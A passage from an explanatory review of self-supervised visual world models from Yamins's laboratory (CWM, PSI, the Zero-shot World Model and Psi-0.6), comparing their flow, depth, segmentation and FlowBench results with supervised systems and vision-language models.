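With access to probabilities, the flow readout no longer has to compare finished images. Kim and colleagues add a white spot to the first frame and run the model with and without it, as in CWM. For each hidden patch of the second frame, they then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean distribution P and the perturbed distribution Q:

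KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and the patch with the largest value marks the tracer's destination. Suppose a patch has two possible codes, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in the clean run and 60% and 40% in the perturbed run. The divergence is 0.23. At an unrelated patch, where the probabilities shift to 88% and 12%, it is 0.002. The same code remains more likely at both patches, so two sampled images might show no tracer, but the divergence still reveals it. On a small subset of DAVIS, comparing probabilities instead of colours reduced the average error from 8.5 pixels to 5.1.

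Sharp predictions alone did not make the readouts accurate. Kim and colleagues tried the colour-based method on Stable Video Diffusion, which generates realistic frames, and got an average error of 75 pixels. That model represents a frame as a whole, so a small spot gets lost or causes changes elsewhere. Cosmos, NVIDIA's world model, had an error of 35 pixels at best. It generates patches from top left to bottom right, so the known patches of the second frame normally have to come from the top of the image, where they reveal less about the motion.

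On the main TAP-Vid test, Kotar and colleagues report these scores, with the average error in pixels:

| Method | DAVIS: average Jaccard | DAVIS: error | Kubric: average Jaccard | Kubric: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT (supervised) | 41.8 | 25.3 | 71.9 | 5.6 |
| SEA-RAFT (supervised) | 43.4 | 20.2 | 75.1 | 6.5 |
| SMURF (no labels) | 30.6 | 27.3 | 65.8 | 6.8 |
| CWM | 15.0 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
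| PSI | 44.2 | 11.2 | 65.5 | 5.1 |

PSI has the highest average Jaccard only on DAVIS, where it leads by less than a point, although its average error there is little more than half of SEA-RAFT's. On Kubric it trails SEA-RAFT by almost ten points. The supervised networks were trained on simulated video, so Kubric, which is also simulated, suits them better than real footage does. The table includes only systems that compare two frames at a time, not dedicated trackers that follow a point through every frame.

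Opt-CWM is also missing. It scored 47.5 on DAVIS, above PSI's 44.2, and had lower error. (Their Kubric scores are not comparable because the two papers used different samples of videos.) A squared-error predictor with a better tracer therefore tracked points in real videos more accurately than the much larger PSI. The CWM row also comes from the basic version, which used a red square as its tracer. The increase from 15.0 to 44.2 thus reflects better measurement as well as a better predictor, and blur was probably not the main obstacle to accurate flow.

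### Feeding flow back into training

PSI also adds integration, which turns a readout into a new kind of token that the model can take as input or predict. Kotar and colleagues did this with flow:

1. They trained a quantizer of the same design on flow fields, and gave the flow patches their own pointers. The numerical codes are the same as for colour, so the network needs no new output module.
2. They placed the flow tokens between the two frames, giving the order first frame, camera motion, flow, second frame. When the model reaches the flow tokens, it learns to predict motion from an image. When it reaches the second frame, it learns to draw the result of a known motion.
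3. They resumed training from an earlier checkpoint, for another 0.5 trillion tokens on the new sequences.

In a 2026 paper on the same design, Venkatesh and colleagues add that training hides a random share of the flow tokens, from none to all, so the model can work from a complete flow field, a single arrow or no motion at all.

A single arrow makes a cleaner segmentation prompt than a copied patch, which keeps its old lighting and can drag a shadow along with the object. The program "pokes" a point by giving it a flow token, sets the camera motion to zero and lets the model complete the flow field. After R pokes, with motions f_r and resulting flow fields F_r, each location u gets the score

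m(u) = (1/R) Σ_r f_r · F_r(u)

Points that consistently move with the poke score high and form the segment, while those that stay still or drift in unrelated directions have average scores near zero.

To test such segments, the lab built SpelkeBench, mainly from 500 photographs in an existing segmentation dataset. Venkatesh and colleagues removed background such as sky, then fixtures such as sinks and traffic signs, and kept images in which every remaining outline fitted the definition of a Spelke object. They judged by eye what could move, and the lab that made the test had also proposed the definition. The usual score is mean intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true segments share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over objects.

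On SpelkeBench, Kotar and colleagues report that flow tokens raised PSI's score from 0.58 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the supervised SAM and 0.46 for DINOv2. They label the test automatic segmentation, but the SAM and DINOv2 scores match those from the companion paper's easier test, in which each system receives a point on the object. In that test, CWM scored 0.48 and SpelkeNet, a related model that predicts only flow, scored 0.68. When the systems had to find every object unaided, SpelkeNet's score fell to 0.57 and SAM2 scored highest at 0.68, though SAM2 also proposed far more segments that matched no object.

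Photo editing provides better evidence that these segments are useful. Venkatesh and colleagues gave SpelkeNet's segments and SAM's to four programs that move objects within photographs. In all four, the moved object overlapped its correct position more with SpelkeNet's segments than with SAM's. In the best program, the overlap was 0.78 with SpelkeNet's segments, up from 0.63 with SAM's.

For depth, flow tokens allow the model to predict the motion caused by a sideways or upward camera step without first generating an image. Kotar and colleagues give no depth score from before this change, so its effect is unknown. Their final scores are the same as those of a 1-billion-parameter model in *3D Scene Understanding Through Local Random Access Sequence Modeling* (Lee, Kotar and colleagues, 2025). The scores measure the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth.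 On NYUv2, which shows mostly static rooms, the model reached 87.3%, against 85.7% for IndoorDepth, the best rival trained without depth labels. On BONN, where people move about, the gap was wider, at 88.9% to 82.7%. The rivals learn from the geometry of static scenes and get no useful signal from anything that moves. But when Lee and colleagues used depth maps to generate new views of a scene, maps from the supervised Depth Anything V2 still gave more accurate images than maps from their own model.

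The largest reported gain was in video prediction. When given one frame and used to predict the next half second, the original PSI often produced a still image, even of a person in mid-stride. With flow tokens, the model first generates a motion and then the frame that results from it. On Kotar and colleagues' measure of video quality, where lower is better, the score improved from 223 to 198 on DAVIS and from 307 to 173 on YouTube videos. The second model had also trained on half a trillion more tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer training. A control model given the same extra training on video alone would show how much.

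It is also unclear how much the model improved by learning from its own readouts. Kotar and colleagues say only that the flow fields were extracted from their video dataset. In the companion papers, Lee and colleagues computed training flow with RAFT, and Venkatesh and colleagues used SEA-RAFT. Both are supervised networks, so the companion models' segments and depth depend indirectly on the labels that CWM was meant to avoid. Opt-CWM's estimates could replace that flow, but Kotar and colleagues have not reported training with them, and flow is the only readout they have integrated.

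## Can one general model replace task-specific systems?

In 2026, Yamins's laboratory published two models that test the case for generality in different ways. Like the original CWM, the Zero-shot World Model uses a squared-error predictor trained on raw video without labels. Ψ-0.6 adds language and covers far more tasks, but it relies more on outside help.

### Learning from children's head cameras

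Aw and colleagues trained the Zero-shot World Model on BabyView, 868 hours of video from head cameras that 34 children wore between the ages of about five months and five years. They used pairs of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, with 10% of the second frame's patches visible. They trained a second version on 132 hours of one child's recordings, and a third on about 7,000 hours of internet video and computer vision datasets. The third version served as a rough upper limit on what more varied data could achieve.

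The table gives results for the versions with 1 billion parameters. Flow accuracy is the share of points placed within a set distance of their true positions on TAP-Vid's DAVIS videos, averaged over five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. The depth task is to identify which of two points is further away, so guessing scores 50%. The segment score is mean intersection over union on SpelkeBench.

| System | Flow (%) | Depth (%) | Segments |
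|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model, 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0 | 96.1 | 0.610 |
| Zero-shot World Model, children's video | 65.0 | 89.3 | 0.500 |
| DINOv3 | 37.5 | 63.1 | 0.484 |
| V-JEPA2 | 29.3 | 46.6 | 0.252 |
| Best supervised system on the same input | 62.5 (DPFlow) | 100.0 (FoundationStereo) | 0.622 (SAM2) |

The flow result is the most impressive, since a model trained on children's video beat supervised flow networks on real footage. But the test favors this model, because about half of the frame pairs are more than 30 frames apart, and Opt-CWM's similar lead disappeared when the gap was short. The test also gives every system only two frames. CoTracker3, a supervised point tracker, scores 58.0% with two frames and 74.5% when given the whole video. On the simulated Kubric videos, the model trained on children's video scores slightly below the supervised systems.

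For depth, the model has an advantage over MiDaS and MonoDepth2, which scored 88.3% and 94.2%, because it uses a real stereo pair and they use a single image. FoundationStereo also uses both views and made no errors. The scores are based on 103 questions, so the five-point difference between the 1-billion-parameter model and the 170-million-parameter version, which scored 94.2%, is only five answers.

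In segmentation, the children's-video model roughly ties with the best version of Mask2Former, a supervised network that scored 0.506, and clearly trails SAM2. The version trained on more varied data nearly matches SAM2.

Aw and colleagues also built a physics test from 100 pairs of photographs in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. The model receives the first photograph, the hand's new position and some fixed background, and predicts the second photograph. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting scene. Measured by pixel error, the children's-video model was correct 95% of the time. V-JEPA2 was correct 96% of the time when scored on its own features, but only 37% after training on BabyView.

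This is a lenient test, because a prediction can pass even if it places the object well short of its true position. When one object supported another, the predicted motion of the main object was off by more than 20 pixels on average, compared with 7 pixels when a single object moved as a whole.

The single-child version performed about as well as the full BabyView version on most tasks. This held even when it saw the recordings only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day.

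### How much of the result comes from the readout?

Aw and colleagues tested DINOv3 and V-JEPA2 without trained probes by comparing the features of image patches. For flow, they took the patch at the query point and found the patch with the most similar features in the second frame. For depth, they did the same matching on a stereo pair. For segments, they grouped the patches whose features were similar enough to those of a starting patch. They tried many layers and similarity thresholds and reported each model's best segmentation result.

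They then applied feature matching to their own 170-million-parameter model. Its flow accuracy fell from 61.6% to 52.6%, and its segmentation score fell from 0.496 to 0.417. With the same readout, its features are better than DINOv3's for flow and worse for segmentation. DINOv3's segmentation score rises to 0.568 when it receives images with four times as many pixels, which puts it ahead of the children's-video model.

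Results also depend on how much of each frame is hidden during training. A version trained with 90% of both frames hidden reached 54.2% on flow with the usual tracer readout. Its segmentation score hardly changed, at 0.479, so showing the whole first frame mainly helps the model match points between frames.

These comparisons test what each model can do without labels, so they do not show whether the Zero-shot World Model would beat DINOv3 with a trained head. An engineer who already has labels would be choosing between those two. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that feature models can score poorly here and still have useful representations.

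### Development and the brain

The researchers measured how much training each ability needed to reach 80% of its eventual improvement. Relative depth took 4.6% of the run, physics 8.7%, flow 17.4% and segmentation at least 69.8%. A full run covers about 950 hours of video, equivalent to 95 days of a young child's waking life, so relative depth reached the 80% level after the equivalent of four or five days.

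The order reflects the tests more than it reflects development. The depth readout is built from flow, so depth cannot truly precede flow. Ranking two points by depth tolerates larger errors than locating one point precisely. Aw and colleagues also advise caution, and note that a proper comparison would need matching tests for children and models.

To compare the model with the brain, the researchers fitted linear functions from the model's features to human brain scans and to recordings from macaque visual cortex. A score of 1 means the features predict the responses as well as noise in the data allows. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on BabyView averaged 1.01 across higher visual areas, compared with 0.96 for V-JEPA2 trained on the same video. V-JEPA2 with its standard training data scored highest, at 1.07.

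The Zero-shot World Model therefore loses less performance when its training data is restricted to what children see. In every model tested, though, early layers best matched early visual areas and deeper layers matched higher ones, so this resemblance does not specifically support CWM's account of vision. The brain data also came from still images, so it could not test the motion-based readouts.

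### Ψ-0.6 adds language

Ψ-0.6 is an 8-billion-parameter successor to PSI that can also take in or predict text and depth. In the Ψ-0.6 paper, Aw and colleagues call a chain of such predictions a "stream of thought". For instance, the model can predict the flow that an instruction describes, generate the resulting scene and then answer a question about it.

The most direct comparison with specialists comes from FlowBench, a benchmark of hypothetical object movements. A system receives an image and an instruction, such as "move the table half a metre to the right", and predicts the resulting flow. The prediction counts as correct if its average error over the moving pixels is at most 40% of the true displacement.

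Ψ-0.6 was correct in 56.4% of 622 cases, compared with 50.8% for a pipeline of specialized models in which Grounding DINO finds the named object, SAM2 outlines it, Depth Pro estimates its distance, and a geometric formula shifts it. The pipeline received the camera's optical parameters, which Ψ-0.6 did not. The typical error of the two systems was almost the same, but the pipeline was much better at direction, with an average angular error of 1.4 degrees against 8.1 for Ψ-0.6.

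Ψ-0.6 scored 56.4% with two special decoding methods and 31.8% without them. With these methods, it first predicts flow for the patches most likely to move, and it amplifies the influence of the instruction.

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same laboratory, reports that Ψ-0.6 scored 52.1% before training on the benchmark's simulated scenes and 61.7% afterwards. With 622 cases, the first score is indistinguishable from the pipeline's, so the general model matched the specialists without training for the task and outperformed them after training.

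FlowBench also includes questions about the scene after a movement, such as which object would then be closest. None of the FlowBench training in the table below included real robot scenes, so the second column of results tests transfer to them.

| System | Simulated rooms (%) | Real robot scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| Ψ-0.6, before FlowBench training | 24.5 | 37.5 |
| Ψ-0.6, after FlowBench training | 73.1 | 51.4 |
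| Qwen3-VL-8B, before FlowBench training | 46.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after FlowBench training | 76.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort | 60.2 | 89.9 |
| People | 64.2 | 77.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that answers questions about images in text, beat Ψ-0.6 in both settings after the same kind of training. Some of Ψ-0.6's improvement probably came from learning how to answer. Before training, it scored only 9.4% on yes-or-no questions about whether a movement was possible, which suggests that many of its replies were unusable. Its transfer to robot scenes was uneven. Its score rose from 23.3% to 63.0% on questions about which object would be closer, but fell from 50.0% to 41.1% on questions about which would be nearer to the camera.

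MindCube, an outside benchmark, tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene. Without training on it, Ψ-0.6 scored up to 51.3%, higher than the open models in Aw and colleagues' comparison. Its score rose to 57.7% when it first estimated the camera movement between views and then picked the view that matched the turn in the question. After training on MindCube, with camera positions as extra input, it reached 76.3%, still below the 83.0% scored by GeoThinker, a system trained for the benchmark.

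The researchers chose the intermediate steps in those tests, but in another experiment Ψ-0.6 learned to choose them through reinforcement learning. For each question about a video, it generated 16 combinations of depth, camera movement and flow. Training rewarded the combinations that made the correct answer more probable than the video alone did. On four benchmarks not used in this training, accuracy rose by an average of 9.0% relative to answering from the video alone, a gain that would turn a score of 50% into 54.5%.

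### Hand-written prompts and borrowed flow

One objection to CWM is that each quantity still needs a hand-written program. To segment an object, the Zero-shot World Model's program moves a patch in eight directions by 25 to 35 pixels, holds the corners of the image still to signal a fixed camera, and selects whatever moves far enough as the segment. Aw and colleagues reply that every model needs some task-specific instruction, and that feature matching does too.

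Programmers still can't write a prompt for every property. They can write one for depth because geometry links depth to motion, but no similar rule reveals whether a mug is clean. Ψ-0.6 avoids this problem by accepting questions in words. It can also learn which intermediate quantities to use, but only from a set that people chose. Its developers list discovering new quantities as an open problem.

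A second objection is that some readouts depend on outside flow networks. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, PSI's flow readout relies on its own predictions, but the original segment and depth readouts pass its generated images to SEA-RAFT, a supervised flow network. After integration, PSI predicts flow directly, though it is unclear where its training flow came from. The objection applies least to the Zero-shot World Model, which uses its own flow readout for both depth and segments.

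Ψ-0.6, by contrast, was trained on flow from AllTracker, a point-tracking network, and on depth and camera positions from Depth Anything 3. It therefore learned geometry partly by imitating specialist models, so its success is poor evidence that prediction from raw video would have been enough. The laboratory could in principle replace those sources with readouts like the Zero-shot World Model's. Aw and colleagues propose, as future work, feeding such readouts back into the predictor.

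### Speed and size

Tracer readouts are slow. With one tracer in each of a frame's 1,024 patches, a flow field would take 1,025 runs of the predictor, and a segment built from eight simulated movements would take more than 8,000. A specialised flow network produces the whole field in one run.

Integration and distillation both reduce the computation needed. Ψ-0.6 also saves time by generating 32 patches in sequence and the rest in parallel. In Aw and colleagues' FlowBench tests, generating every patch in sequence raised accuracy only from 54.0% to 54.2%. However, most of those scenes contain a single moving object, so they may be unusually easy to complete in parallel.

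Models that predict probabilities have also been much larger. PSI has 7 billion parameters, whereas the smaller Zero-shot World Model has 170 million and took about 350 hours of processor time on NVIDIA H100 chips to train. Despite its size, PSI did not estimate flow better. On the same DAVIS measure, *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* reports 65.2% for PSI, while the 170-million-parameter model reached 71.3% after training on varied video. SEA-RAFT scores 58.7% in both papers, which suggests that the tests match.

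A small squared-error model is therefore enough for flow between two frames, but it is less suitable when the outcome is uncertain. In 12 informal trials, the Zero-shot World Model predicted that a heavy object would push a light one aside and that a light object would stop against a heavy one. But it gives only one prediction, without indicating how likely the struck object is to move. It also takes only two frames as input, too few to test its memory for objects that have gone out of sight. The laboratory is building a version that handles several frames and predicts probabilities.

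### Categories and the return of labels

The Zero-shot World Model can outline a mug but cannot name it. Aw and colleagues list this lack of category concepts among its main limitations. Feature models with trained probes have a clear advantage here. When the researchers trained V-JEPA2 on BabyView and added a probe, it picked the correct category out of 1,000 ImageNet categories 53% of the time. CWM has no prompt for that task, because objects don't move together just because they belong to the same category.

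Ψ-0.6 learns categories through language, which reintroduces labels. More than half of the sequences in its last main training stage combine images or video with captions, questions or other text. These include established sets of human-written questions and answers, such as VQA v2. For FlowBench, the model needed further training on the same kind of questions.

The laboratory can partly defend its approach, since neither set of questions required people to label every example. A language model wrote many of the video questions from existing captions, and a simulator calculated the FlowBench answers. One language interface also serves many tasks, whereas each head serves only one. Even so, Ψ-0.6 needed new training data to answer a new type of question well, a requirement that a general model was originally meant to avoid.

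It is also unclear whether learning all the tasks together makes a model better at each one. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate helpful transfer between tasks from interference. They could do so by training models of the same size on fewer tasks and comparing the results.

### Rival routes to a general model

Large vision-language models are the strongest rivals in these tests. On FlowBench's robot scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.9%, without training on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested them on only part of the question set, and the public robot videos may have appeared in the models' training data. In simulated rooms, where questions often depend on exact distances, both models scored far lower than the fine-tuned Ψ-0.6. Still, they have a large lead on real images, which robots have to work with.

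A text-prompted generator might also serve as the general model. Liu and colleagues trained two image editors, InstructPix2Pix and Qwen-Image-Edit, to show the result of a described movement. The better one placed the object accurately enough to pass in 16.4% of cases, even though the scoring procedure gave it the object's true starting outline. Because both models are image editors, their scores are weak evidence of how the largest video generators would perform.

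Simulating a scene before answering has so far made Ψ-0.6's answers worse, although this ability should be its distinctive advantage. Liu and colleagues tested the same trained model in simulated rooms and found that it was 55.7% accurate when it answered directly and 50.7% accurate when it first generated the outcome. Accuracy fell most on questions that depend on the exact positions of several objects. In one example, the generated image had lost the coloured dot that identified the object in question.

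Better simulation could still help. Showing GPT-6 Astra the real outcome of a movement in a robot scene raised its accuracy from 89.9% to 93.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 13 points before FlowBench training. An accurate simulated frame might help similarly, but for the strongest models the possible gain on this test is only about three points.
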